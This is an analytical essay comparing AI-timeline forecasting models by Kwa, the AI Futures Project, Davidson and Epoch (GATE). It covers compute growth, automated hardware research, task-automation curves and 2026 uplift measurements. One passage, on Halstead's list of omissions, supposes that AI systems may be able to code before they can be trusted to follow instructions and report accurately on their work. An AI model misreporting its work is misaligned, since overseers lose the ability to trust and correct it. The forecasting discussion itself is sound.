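| Later milestones | How far above the best humans AI must be; upper limits on taste | Definitions and judgement |

Data on a parameter doesn't always narrow it down much. Present coding uplift is one of the easier quantities in the table to study. METR found that AI sped up coding by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey inside Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average factor of 4. Kokotajlo cites both in the AI Futures Project's August update and settled on 2.

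The model's website puts the most influential of the 33 values on five main sliders, so users don't have to set them all. Users can also switch some features off, which turns the detailed model into a simpler one. This makes it easier to see which features matter. Anyone who leaves the other values alone still relies on the developers' guesses.

### Davidson's model: investment as part of the loop

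Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Epoch AI coded it and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where people can enter their own parameters.

Davidson forecasts when AI will be able to readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Like Cotra, he estimates the training compute this would take by comparison with the brain. He also models the earlier period, when AI can do only some of these tasks. A separate parameter sets how much effective compute must grow to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. If this gap is small, partly automated research has little time to speed up progress before full automation arrives.

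During that period, investment, hardware, software and automation all affect one another. Investment buys chips and pays for research. Hardware research produces chips that do more computation per dollar, and software research gets more out of each chip, so both raise effective compute. With more effective compute, AI can do more tasks. Automating tasks in hardware and software research speeds up that research, while automating tasks in the rest of the economy raises output and leaves more money to invest. Investors also put a larger share of that money into AI once they see how useful it is.

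Kwa's model contains only the software part of this. If AI turned out to be less useful than expected, his companies would keep buying chips at the same rate, and only software progress would slow. In Davidson's model, investors would also have less reason to spend, which would slow the growth of compute and delay automation further. If AI turned out to be more useful than expected, investors would spend more, and compute, software and automation would all advance faster.

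To include the extra loop, Davidson has to estimate how quickly investors respond, how long they can keep raising spending and how much hardware research improves chips. Kwa needs only a forecast of compute, which he can take from someone who has studied it in detail. Kwa's approach may well be better for the next two or three years, for which companies have already ordered many of the chips. It is harder to defend for the 2030s, when the amount of compute will depend partly on what AI has achieved by then.

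### GATE: spending as an output

Epoch's *GATE* (2025) is closer to the models economists use to study growth, and it has three modules. The AI development module turns spending on chips, chip factories, data centres and research into effective compute. The automation module determines which tasks AI can do with that compute and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The macroeconomic module combines the work of people and AI with capital such as buildings and machines to produce the economy's output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

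The economy has to divide its compute between training larger systems, which can let AI do new tasks, and running existing ones, which provides more labour for the tasks AI can already do. The AI Futures Model keeps the shares fixed, whereas GATE calculates the best allocation.

An imaginary planner makes this and every other spending choice. The planner can let people consume the economy's output now or invest it in chips, research or ordinary capital to allow more consumption later. The planner tries to maximize the total value of consumption over time, counting future consumption for less than present consumption. Building capacity faster costs more per unit, so the planner can't build all the chip factories at once.

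The model therefore calculates the schedule for AI spending rather than taking it as an input from the forecaster. If the forecaster raises the expected benefit of automation, the planner invests more, compute grows faster and automation arrives earlier.

To produce that schedule, GATE still needs assumptions about how much people value the future, how costly it is to expand quickly, and how much research improves chips and software. Economists have spent decades estimating quantities similar to some of these, but nobody has estimated them for an economy in which machines do most of the work.

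The planner is also an unrealistic investor. In the basic version, it knows exactly how much compute will automate which tasks and cares about everyone's consumption, whereas real companies invest for their own profit and are unsure of the return. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reports that the model suggests large investments in AI followed by economic growth. This result is better evidence of how much investment would be worthwhile than of how much companies will invest.

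Epoch chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the markets for AI and chips will work. Two optional additions make the planner behave more like a real investor. One lets it start uncertain about how compute leads to automation and learn from what happens. Epoch expects this to make investment more moderate. The other makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits spread to the rest of society.

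Users can also choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly to other tasks or all permanently leave the workforce. The truth is presumably in between, but modeling that would require tracking where each group of workers goes and when AI will take over their next tasks.

### The four models compared

The table shows which mechanisms each model represents in its basic form.

| Mechanism | Kwa | AI Futures Model | Davidson | GATE |
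|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main milestone | 99% of AI research | Automated Coder, then superintelligence | All cognitive tasks | Automation of work across the economy |
| What sets the compute requirement | Current automation and its speed | Time horizon; since August 2026 also uplift and revenue | Comparison with the brain | Comparison with the brain |
| Growth of compute | Fixed schedule | Fixed schedule | Depends on investment and hardware research | Depends on the planner's investment and hardware research |
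| Software progress | Staff, compute and automation | The same, plus research taste | Investment and automated research | Investment in research |
| Research taste as a separate skill | No | Yes | No | No |
| Compute needed to run AI workers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware research | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effects of the wider economy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data as a separate input | No | No | No | No |

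The AI Futures Model and GATE add detail about different things. The AI Futures Model describes research inside one AI company more closely than the other models do, but leaves out the economy around that company. GATE models the economy but includes little detail about research inside a company. Davidson's model and GATE can also simulate the period after AI has automated all AI research, though the AI Futures Project notes that neither model's creators claim it represents that period well.

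Kwa's reasons for choosing a small model apply differently to each detailed model. His objection to time horizon doesn't apply to Davidson's model or GATE, which don't use it. Both rely instead on a comparison with the brain, but evolution and engineers may need very different amounts of computation to produce the same ability. The AI Futures Project thinks benchmark trends are now better evidence, though it acknowledges that brain-based forecasts made decades ago have held up surprisingly well.

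### The case for detail

Extending a revenue trend has the same weakness as extending the time-horizon trend. Leading AI companies had about $20 billion in annual revenue in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight, but every earlier technology industry that grew quickly eventually levelled off. The trend doesn't show what would make AI different, or when a shortage of chips would begin to matter.

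A model with separate inputs lets a forecaster change one cause at a time and explore the effects of policies. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training run, so it can estimate what would happen if governments limited the compute available for AI development. The straight-line forecast uses only calendar dates, so it cannot include such a limit. GATE's users can ask similar questions about taxes, subsidies and labour regulation.

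The AI Futures Project argues that models expose assumptions to criticism and also let people combine more considerations than they could by intuition. The group finds that models help it see which arguments matter most, and it guesses that extrapolating trends has a better record overall than intuition alone.

Kokotajlo's own forecast shows this working to some extent. In December, the model conflicted with his sense that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later, but still gave the intuition some weight. He doesn't trust the model very much, but says he trusts no other single method more. He also thinks a model like this is useful only to someone who has already concluded from simpler arguments that AGI within a decade is a serious possibility.

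Writing an assumption down doesn't make it more accurate, though. A reader faced with 33 numbers may find it easier to trust the people who chose them than to check each one, in which case few people examine the judgements even though they are listed in a table. The equations also contain judgements, and those are harder to find. For example, averaging research taste across a company is a choice, but none of the sliders shows that it could have been done differently.

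The added detail has also changed the forecast date of automated coding less than one might expect. The AI Futures Project's three-parameter uplift calculation gives results similar to the full model's, and Kwa, in his note for METR, describes the full model's conclusions as "fairly robust to simplifications". For estimating a median date for automated coding, the simple models seem to give most of what the detailed ones do. The extra parameters are more useful for exploring what happens after coding is automated, or what happens if spending, chip supply or government policy departs from the trend.

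### What the detailed models leave out

None of these models treats data as a separate input, and GATE leaves out both its quantity and its quality. Lifland, who adjusts his forecast for data shortages, expects them to matter mostly if AI developers can't fully rely on AI-generated data. If generated data works well, shortages may matter less than the models' critics expect.

The models also reduce algorithmic progress to a single number. A new algorithm might save a lot of compute in large systems but almost none in small ones, or improve programming without improving research judgement. The *GATE* paper acknowledges the first problem. *GATE* also uses a fixed list of tasks, so automation never creates new kinds of work for people, and the model leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI.

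The AI Futures Model leaves out the economy, which matters most after an Automated Coder arrives, when AI could start to speed up chip design and production. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, corrects for this by hand with rough adjustments that he acknowledges are arbitrary. He limits the time between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In each simulation, the maximum is equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. In a quarter of the simulations he also sets a minimum of six months, because real research has steps that the equations don't include.

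Halstead lists a less familiar omission in the August update from the AI Futures Project. AI systems might become technically able to do all the coding before companies can trust them to follow instructions and report accurately on their work. These problems reduce the uplift companies get from AI today, so the recent trend already reflects their effect. But if reliability improves more slowly than technical skill, unreliability could become the main limit on automation, and the trend would flatten.

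Governments and companies could also choose to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project used to be unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for this, and some of its forecasters had assumed that the forecasts did not. Since August, it has given all its dates for a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

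## Does it matter that hardware research could be automated too?

The AI Futures Model and the model in Kwa's note for METR both use a fixed schedule for compute. Economists call such an input exogenous, meaning that nothing inside the model can change it. But better AI could make compute grow faster by designing chips that do more computation per dollar, helping factories produce more of them, and enlarging the economy that pays for them. Compute would then be endogenous, because it would depend on AI progress as well as drive it.

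A forecaster could allow for this by writing a faster schedule, but it would then apply in every simulation, including those in which AI can't help design chips until 2040.

### Better chips and better software in GATE

Epoch's *GATE* uses a matching pair of equations for hardware and software research:

H′/H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^(λ_H)

S′/S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^(λ_S)

*H* is hardware efficiency, the amount of computation per year that a dollar's worth of chips can do, and *S* is software efficiency. The left side of each equation is a growth rate. *I* is annual spending on the corresponding research (hardware or software), and λ sets how much extra spending helps. φ sets how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. θ is a constant that makes the equation match recent growth, which Epoch estimates at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software.

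With the default λ of 0.14, multiplying the hardware research budget by ten raises hardware's growth rate only from 27.5% to about 38% a year. But progress slows less as hardware improves than as software does. If spending stays the same, doubling efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 5% for hardware and 20% for software. Epoch also multiplies each growth rate by a fraction that shrinks to zero as efficiency approaches a ceiling. For hardware, the default ceiling is 100,000 times the starting level.

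Epoch uses money as the research input in these equations to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, so the equations leave out AI systems that design chips. In GATE, AI can therefore speed up chip research only by making the economy richer or the investment more worthwhile, which is a weaker effect than automating the research itself.

Hardware and software differ most in how they change effective compute, *C*:

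C′ = C × (S′/S) − δ × C + I × H × S

Here *I* is spending on new chips and δ is the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Growth in software efficiency multiplies the whole of *C*, because a better algorithm can run on chips that companies already own. Hardware efficiency appears only in the last term, with new purchases, because a better design doesn't improve chips already in data centres.

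Epoch sets δ at 30% a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. If today's AI chips also last longer, old designs will stay in use longer than GATE assumes.

### From a design to a working cluster

A better design also takes time to become a product. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) includes a delay of about a year between hardware research and the production of new chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build a factory first. That figure is an average over designs that need a new factory and designs that don't. For new factories alone, the *GATE* paper cites a study of 635 construction projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to reach production, depending on the region. The finished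 chips then have to go into clusters with enough electricity, cooling and fast connections between machines.

GATE represents most of these obstacles as higher prices for expanding quickly. At the default settings, this multiplies the cost of adding chips by 3.75 when the yearly rate is half the existing stock, and by ten when it equals the existing stock.

The formula bases the extra cost on how much computing power is added, whatever the number of chips, so gains from a better design incur the same extra cost as gains from buying more chips. If companies are already adding as much computing power each year as they have in total, doubling hardware efficiency gets them only 28% more new computing power for the same money. In reality, a factory that can make the better chip would avoid much of this cost, so GATE probably understates how much a good design helps in the short run.

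Even without these costs, the existing stock of chips delays the benefit. Suppose the world's AI chips provide 100 units of computing power, the total doubles every year, and 30% of the existing power is lost each year. To get from 100 to 200, companies must buy 130 units, because only 70 of the original units survive. Now suppose chips with twice the performance for the same price go on sale at the start of the first year. The same budget buys 260 units, and the total reaches 330 instead of 200.

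| Years after the new chips go on sale | Total with the old design | Total with the new design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 200 | 330 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 400 | 751 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,566 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,176 | 1.99 |

The stock gets 90% of the benefit after about 2.2 years. If the chip first needs a factory that takes two years to build, it reaches that point more than four years after engineers finish the design. A doubling of software efficiency would bring the ratio to 2 as soon as a new system is trained.

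Slower growth makes the wait longer, because old chips make up more of the total. If the stock grew by only 26% a year, 44% of the benefit would arrive in the first year, and reaching 90% would take almost four years. Davidson expects worldwide spending on AI chips to grow at about this rate, doubling every three years, once investors recognise what AI could earn. He bases this on recent chip revenue, the time needed to build factories and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.

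### Davidson's hardware loop

Davidson's model includes AI doing chip research. From historical data, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. For software, he estimates about 1.25 doublings. These figures make hardware research look like an excellent use of AI labour.

Davidson assumes that annual hardware research spending will start growing by 17% a year instead of about 5%, but so much has already been spent that cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. Automation can raise research input much faster. If AI does half of the tasks in hardware research, Davidson's formula gives between 2 and 8 times as much research work per year, and this multiplies any increase from higher spending.

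He also assumes the gain is limited, because researchers need laboratories and machines as well as ideas. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise total economic output only about 6-fold.

The economic part of the loop is weaker at first. If AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training runs grows four percentage points faster. That hardly matters while companies roughly double their compute every year by taking a larger share of the economy's resources. It matters more once AI investment reaches the largest share that investors will support, because spending can then grow only as fast as the economy.

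Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. With his best-guess inputs, this takes about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 years if AI helps automate software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy. Because the comparison adds all three at once, it is unclear how much of the seven-year difference comes from automating hardware research.

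His simulations do show when hardware progress speeds up. The table gives median doubling times, in years.

| Time before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Computation per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In Davidson's model, hardware progress is only slightly faster five years before full automation than ten years before, and most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. By then, little time remains for new chips to replace old ones. Davidson thinks the model's growth rates for world output are too high, because it has no delay between developing an AI system and using it.

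Hardware probably accounts for a smaller share of progress now than in these simulations, because Davidson deliberately chose a slow starting rate for software. Software efficiency initially doubles every 2.5 years in the simulations, but it doubles about every five months at Kwa's rate of fivefold growth per year.

### How far could this move the date of automation?

The next table uses Kwa's equations for a rough test of this. It repeats the earlier illustrative calculation, which gave autumn 2032, and changes only how fast compute grows from 2029.

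| Growth of compute from 2029 | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 4x a year | Early 2031 |
| 2.6x a year, with no slowdown | Late 2031 |
| Kwa's schedule, 2x a year and slowly falling | Autumn 2032 |
| 1.5x a year | Spring 2034 |
| 1.25x a year | Early 2037 |

If AI's help with chips entirely prevented the slowdown that Kwa expects, the milestone would arrive about ten months earlier. This is probably an overestimate, because the help would have to take effect in 2029. In the same calculation, AI reaches 90% automation of AI research around the start of that year. If AI were equally good at chip design by then, its first designs would go on sale about a year later and take roughly two more years to spread through the stock of chips. Most of the benefit would arrive in 2032, shortly before the milestone.

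Leaving out automated hardware research does little harm to a forecast that AI research will be automated in the early 2030s. It does more harm in simulations where automation is slow, because AI then has many years to improve chips before it can do 99% of AI research. A fixed schedule for hardware progress makes those late dates later than they should be.

Limits on energy, chip production and investment could change the date by more. In Kwa's schedule, yearly compute growth doesn't fall to 1.25x until 2058. If shortages slowed growth to that rate in 2029, 99% automation would arrive more than four years later than under his schedule. The delay is this long partly because companies in his model use compute both to build larger systems and to run the experiments that improve software.

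An endogenous model doesn't automatically include these limits either. GATE caps total compute according to how much heat the Earth can get rid of, but the default cap is about 20 billion times the compute available for running AI at the start of the simulation, so it doesn't account for constraints such as whether a data centre can get a power connection in 2030. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that the model's rising costs of expansion may not fully capture shortages of electricity or advanced chip factories, and suggests modelling them explicitly.

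AI might help relieve such shortages, for example by getting more chips out of existing factories. But a shortage can begin before AI is able to help, and it would delay the AI systems that could end it. Studying power and chip supply up to 2032 would therefore improve Kwa's forecast of automated research more than adding a hardware research loop would.

### After AI research is automated

The omission matters more for the time between an Automated Coder and superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Lifland adjusted his model's results for this interval, raising the probability that it lasts less than one year from 26% to 30%, and less than three years from 43% to 60%.

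One of his two main reasons was that AI could automate hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. He expects these to take longer than software research, but thinks they might make a substantial difference within a year. His other reason was that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments and so less compute. Lifland also expects that unknown mistakes in the model made takeoff look too fast, but he thinks the reasons to expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts are stronger.

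He added 17 percentage points to takeoffs under three years, 13 of them to takeoffs lasting one to three years. That is about when better chips would start to make up a large part of the stock of chips. He attributes the increase particularly to hardware and the economy, because they could bring superintelligence within three years even if AI's improving research taste alone can't keep software progress accelerating.

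Hardware was not among Lifland's main reasons for adjusting the date of automated coding, which suggests that he considers it a minor influence there.

After automation, the omission matters less if software can keep improving quickly on a fixed set of chips. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives about a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself in this way. His median guess is that the acceleration would multiply the useful work from each unit of computation by about 300 before it ended. If he is right, AI could become far more capable before new chips made much difference, and a fixed compute schedule would be a reasonable simplification for that period.

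In the other 35% of cases, further progress depends much more on additional compute. The AI Futures Model includes simulations of this kind, in which self-improvement fizzles out and AI needs more chips to reach superintelligence. The fixed schedule then largely determines how long that takes, although by this stage AI can do all the software research and could presumably do much of the chip research too. Davidson expects AI to be improving chip designs and factory output years before it can do every cognitive task, so compute could be growing very quickly by then. He also says it might not be, because hardware research may have become much harder, physical experiments may slow it down, and companies may put AI to work in chip production too late for it to help.

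## How much computing power automates how many tasks?

A timeline model needs a curve showing how many tasks AI can do with a given amount of effective compute, but modellers have very little data to draw it with. In the discussion of Kwa's February note, a reader who had varied the equations reported that the shape of this curve and the growth of compute seemed to determine most of the result. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

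### From one threshold to many

Cotra's 2020 report used a single threshold, the amount of computation needed to train AI that could transform the economy, and modeled no partial automation below it. She estimated the threshold by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. For example, a brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second does about 10^24 in its first 30 years, which is one guide to how much computation it takes to learn what an adult knows. Her central estimate was far higher, about 10^36.5 operations. *GATE* adopts that figure, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41 based on her distribution.

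The highest requirement is a hundred million times the lowest, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the largest training run would reach them only eight years apart. Starting from GATE's figure of 5 × 10^25 operations in January 2025, it would reach the lowest requirement in spring 2032, the central one in autumn 2035 and the highest in spring 2040. Growth would probably slow down, which would widen the gap.

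Davidson spread the thresholds across a gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation, and GATE uses a simple version of this idea. In GATE, AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start. Once effective compute passes a first threshold, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, reaching 100% at the full requirement. With the default settings, this rise takes up the last 5.9 of the 10.8 orders of magnitude between the largest training run and the full requirement. Automating another 10% of the economy's tasks then takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

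*GATE* acknowledges that the evidence for this gap is weak. Its default combines studies suggesting that AI could automate a substantial amount of work over the next decade with a trend of compute growing by five orders of magnitude per decade. Users can set the gap anywhere from roughly four to nine orders of magnitude. If compute grows tenfold a year, the low end gives about four years of partial automation and the high end gives about nine.

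GATE also lets a company compensate for a system's limited training by using more compute to run it. By default, a system can do tasks with thresholds up to about 300 times its training compute, but a task with a threshold ten times its training compute takes a hundred times as much compute to run. Whether AI can do a task therefore depends partly on how much someone will pay to run it. Kwa's model doesn't include this tradeoff.

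The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model both use logistic curves, the first with a ceiling of 105% (for coding) and the second with a ceiling of 100%. The AI Futures Project argues that with a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better than AI at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic. This supports a ceiling above 100%, but not 105% in particular. In the earlier hand calculation with constant growth, full automation would arrive in mid-2031 with a ceiling of 101%, in autumn 2029 with 105%, and in early 2029 with 110%.

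### The cost of the last tenth

On Kwa's curve, equal steps in log-odds require multiplying effective compute by the same factor. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated is a step of 2.4, the same as going from 50% to about 92%. If 1/v is 2.8, near the middle of Kwa's range, either step takes an 820-fold increase. The increase is 36-fold at the low end of his range and 24,000-fold at the high end.

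The next table compares the four curves, using GATE's default settings and the same slope, 1/v = 2.8, for both logistic curves. The row for the 105% ceiling therefore shows the effect of the ceiling, not the AI Futures Model's own results.

| Curve | From 50% to 90% of tasks | From 90% to 99% | From 99% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold (Cotra) | No increase | No increase | No increase |
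| Straight line (*GATE*) | 440-fold | 4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Logistic, ceiling of 105% | 200-fold | 17-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% (Kwa) | 470-fold | 820-fold | No amount is enough |

Apart from Cotra's, the curves give fairly similar answers up to 90%, though some of that similarity is coincidence, because GATE's tasks cover the whole economy. Beyond 90% they differ by a factor of about 200. At January 2026 growth rates, the last nine percentage points take about six months on GATE's line and more than two and a half years on Kwa's curve.

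The two logistic models look further apart than they are because their milestones differ. Kwa estimates that the AI Futures Model's median uplift for an Automated Coder, 32x, corresponds to automating only 97% of tasks. Going from 97% to 99% takes about another 15 months in the hand calculation, so Kwa's more demanding milestone accounts for some of the later date.

### Why a logistic curve?

In his note for METR, Kwa gives two reasons for using a logistic curve. It is the simplest function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It also matches his intuition that once AI does more than half of the research, each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work.

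Simplicity is a weak reason to choose Kwa's curve, because other curves are about as simple. If the task thresholds followed a bell curve that agreed with Kwa's curve at 50% and 90%, going from 90% to 99% would take a 150-fold increase in effective compute, compared with 820-fold under Kwa's curve.

His intuition fits the logistic curve only near the top. With 1/v at 2.8, cutting the share of tasks that AI can't yet do from 50% to 25% takes a 22-fold increase in effective compute. Cutting it from 10% to 5% takes an 8-fold increase, and later halvings take about 7-fold increases. Another commenter suggested a power law for this share, which fits the intuition exactly because every halving takes the same multiple of effective compute. He considered the two curves very similar, and thought that the data on time horizons gave the power law some support.

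Kwa's curve and the matching power law are very similar at high levels of automation. When people still do 1% of tasks on Kwa's curve, they do 1.01% on the power law. But when AI does half of the tasks on Kwa's curve, it does none on the power law. The available evidence comes from this lower part of the curve.

### What if the last tasks are harder in kind?

All four approaches assume that enough effective compute would automate every task, or get arbitrarily close to doing so. If 5% of research tasks instead need something else, such as judgement that AI could learn only from experiments lasting months, the automated fraction would level off at 95% and uplift would never pass 20x, so Kwa's milestone would never be reached. If effective compute could automate those tasks, but they needed a million times more of it than otherwise similar tasks, then at the growth rates of January 2026 AI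 would automate them more than five years after the similar ones.

The AI Futures Model can represent a milder version of this. One of its settings controls whether AI becomes able to do nearly all coding tasks at once or remains unable to do a few of them long after it can do most. Kwa's curve has a single slope, so his model can't make the last tasks unusually hard to automate without also slowing the automation of ordinary ones.

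Some evidence suggests that tasks differ in kind. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports demonstrations in which AI completed very large software engineering tasks with only moderately sophisticated supporting software. These were tasks whose results people can check easily and cheaply, and for them size may no longer be the main obstacle. Much research is expensive to check or depends on new ideas, so progress on easy-to-check tasks is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do it. Anthropic wrote in April 2026, in a passage Kwa quotes, that AI was speeding up its engineering much more than its research judgement.

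Some evidence also points against a sharp divide. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. Halstead takes this as a sign that human-level coding may be near too. But these tests also used tasks with verifiable answers, so they don't show how well AI judges research whose value takes years to become clear.

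Even a firm ceiling of 95% would leave room for a large acceleration of research.

### Inferring the slope from two guesses

In Kwa's model, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so the odds, f/(1 − f), equal uplift minus one. Uplift figures for two dates are therefore enough to calculate how fast the log-odds are rising. Kwa did this while discussing his note with Lifland. He assumed that AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025, an uplift of 1.25x. For the start of 2026, he used the AI Futures Model website's figure of 1.6x, or 37.5% of tasks. Uplift minus one thus grew 2.4-fold, from 0.25 to 0.6, and the natural logarithm of 2.4 gives a slope of 0.88 in log-odds per year.

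Lifland replied that the website was out of date and the figure should have been 1.8x. With that figure, the increase is from 0.25 to 0.8 and the slope is 1.16. If these slopes continued, AI would reach 99% in late 2031 with the original figure and in early 2030 with the corrected one, so correcting a guess by 0.2 moves the date by more than a year and a half.

The guess for 2025 matters even more. With the corrected figure for 2026, a starting share of 10% would bring 99% automation in mid-2028, and 30% would delay it until autumn 2033. The two shares would have been hard to tell apart at the time, because they correspond to uplifts of 1.11x and 1.43x.

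Converting a yearly slope into Kwa's 1/v also requires an estimate of how much effective compute grew during the year. In the discussion he put this at about 45-fold, but the growth rates in his note give 13-fold. The corrected slope implies a 1/v of 3.3 with 45-fold growth and 2.2 with 13-fold growth. The choice doesn't affect the date as long as effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, but it does affect the date once growth slows, as happens in his model after 2029.

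Kwa offered the calculation as evidence against very late dates. If AI gave researchers little help before 2025 and substantial help a year later, the curve must be steep, and the AI Futures Model should give less weight to settings that delay an Automated Coder until 2049. Lifland thought there was too little evidence about present uplift and its trend to support this. He also questioned whether a logistic curve and the formula that converts it into uplift were reasonable. He could believe that uplift would narrow the forecast as much as time horizon does, or slightly more, but not much more without better data.

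Lifland has good reason to doubt the shape. The next table shows five curves fitted to the same two points, 20% in January 2025 and 44% (an uplift of 1.8x) in January 2026, assuming that effective compute keeps growing at a constant rate.

| Curve through the two points | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Straight line, as in *GATE* | Spring 2028 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 105% | Autumn 2028 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | Early 2030 |
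| Power law for the remaining share | Early 2037 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 95% | Never |

The power law gives a date seven years later than Kwa's curve because it gets a much smaller exponent when fitted to these early points. With the same exponent, the two are almost identical near full automation. If the power law was never meant to describe low levels of automation, as its defenders might say, the evidence from 2025 can't determine its slope at all.

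The first version of Kwa's note for METR called the strictly logistic curve a conservative choice. It is conservative compared with a curve that has a 105% ceiling, but not compared with one that has a 95% ceiling or with the fitted power law.

### The uplift measurements of 2026

Kwa hoped to have better data by the middle of the year, and several studies did appear. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Most earlier surveys had asked how much faster people worked. This one also asked how much more valuable their work was, because people with AI often do extra tasks that wouldn't have been worth their time without it, such as building an interactive dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question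 was worded.

The median answers to one question were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. If value gains are a fair stand-in for uplift, the slope was 1.20 over the first year, close to Kwa's corrected figure, and the forecast implies only 0.41 over the second. The respondents apparently expected progress to slow sharply, or perhaps they added a similar amount each time without thinking about exponential curves.

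METR doesn't put much trust in the survey answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. The smallest gains of any subgroup were reported by METR's own staff, who know how badly developers have misjudged AI's help before. In METR's 2025 trial, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Subtracting that much from the survey's figure for March 2025 gives an uplift below 1x, and Kwa's formula can't turn an uplift that low into a meaningful automated fraction.

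METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) relied less on people's impressions. It used 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the study compared this with the time the staff spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which Kwa's formula would convert to between 33% and 92% automation. But the sessions cover only work that people chose to give to AI, including some they would otherwise have skipped. METR presents the method as a way to find an upper limit on productivity gains.

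Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a much steeper slope. In the company's surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which is a slope of 4.3 log-odds a year. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the earlier is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later is a geometric mean. The later survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. After correcting for this, the AI Futures Project estimates that uplift minus one doubles about every 3.5 months, which gives a slope of 2.4. Kokotajlo's own estimate of five months gives a slope of 1.7.

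It is also unclear what the employees meant by 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. If that were true, the paper's author would expect powerful AI much sooner.

Anthropic's figures for merged code don't depend on opinion. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Under his simplest assumption, uplift is the square root of these numbers, so it rose from 1.6x to 2.4x and then 2.8x. The slope is 2.3 a year over the half-year, but 3.5 between the first two of these quarters, when Mythos Preview became available inside the company, and only 1.0 between the last two. Over periods this short, the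 slope depends heavily on when a new model arrives.

Kwa roughly estimates, from a trial with ten relevant developers, that AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same job. Dividing every quarter's output by 1.83 to correct for this lowers the latest uplift from 2.8x to 2.1x. It also lowers the earliest uplift to 1.17x, so the slope rises from 2.3 to 3.7. The correction therefore implies an earlier date for 99% automation, even though it reduces the estimate of how much AI helps.

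The table lists these slopes. Each row starts from 50% automation in March 2026 and continues at a constant slope, so that the dates are comparable.

| Evidence | Log-odds per year | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey, forecast for the next year | 0.4 | Mid-2037 |
| Kwa's two guesses, as corrected | 1.2 | Early 2030 |
| METR survey, past year | 1.2 | Early 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months | 1.7 | Late 2028 |
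| Anthropic's merged code | 2.3 | Early 2028 |
| Anthropic's surveys, uncorrected | 4.3 | Spring 2027 |

At the growth rates of January 2026, Kwa's range for 1/v corresponds to slopes from 0.6 to 1.7. Most of the newer evidence is in the upper half of that range or above it, so it favours dates earlier than his median. The highest figures come from one company and mostly describe coding, which is probably among the easiest parts of research to automate, so they are weak evidence about AI research as a whole and weaker still about the last few per cent of its tasks.

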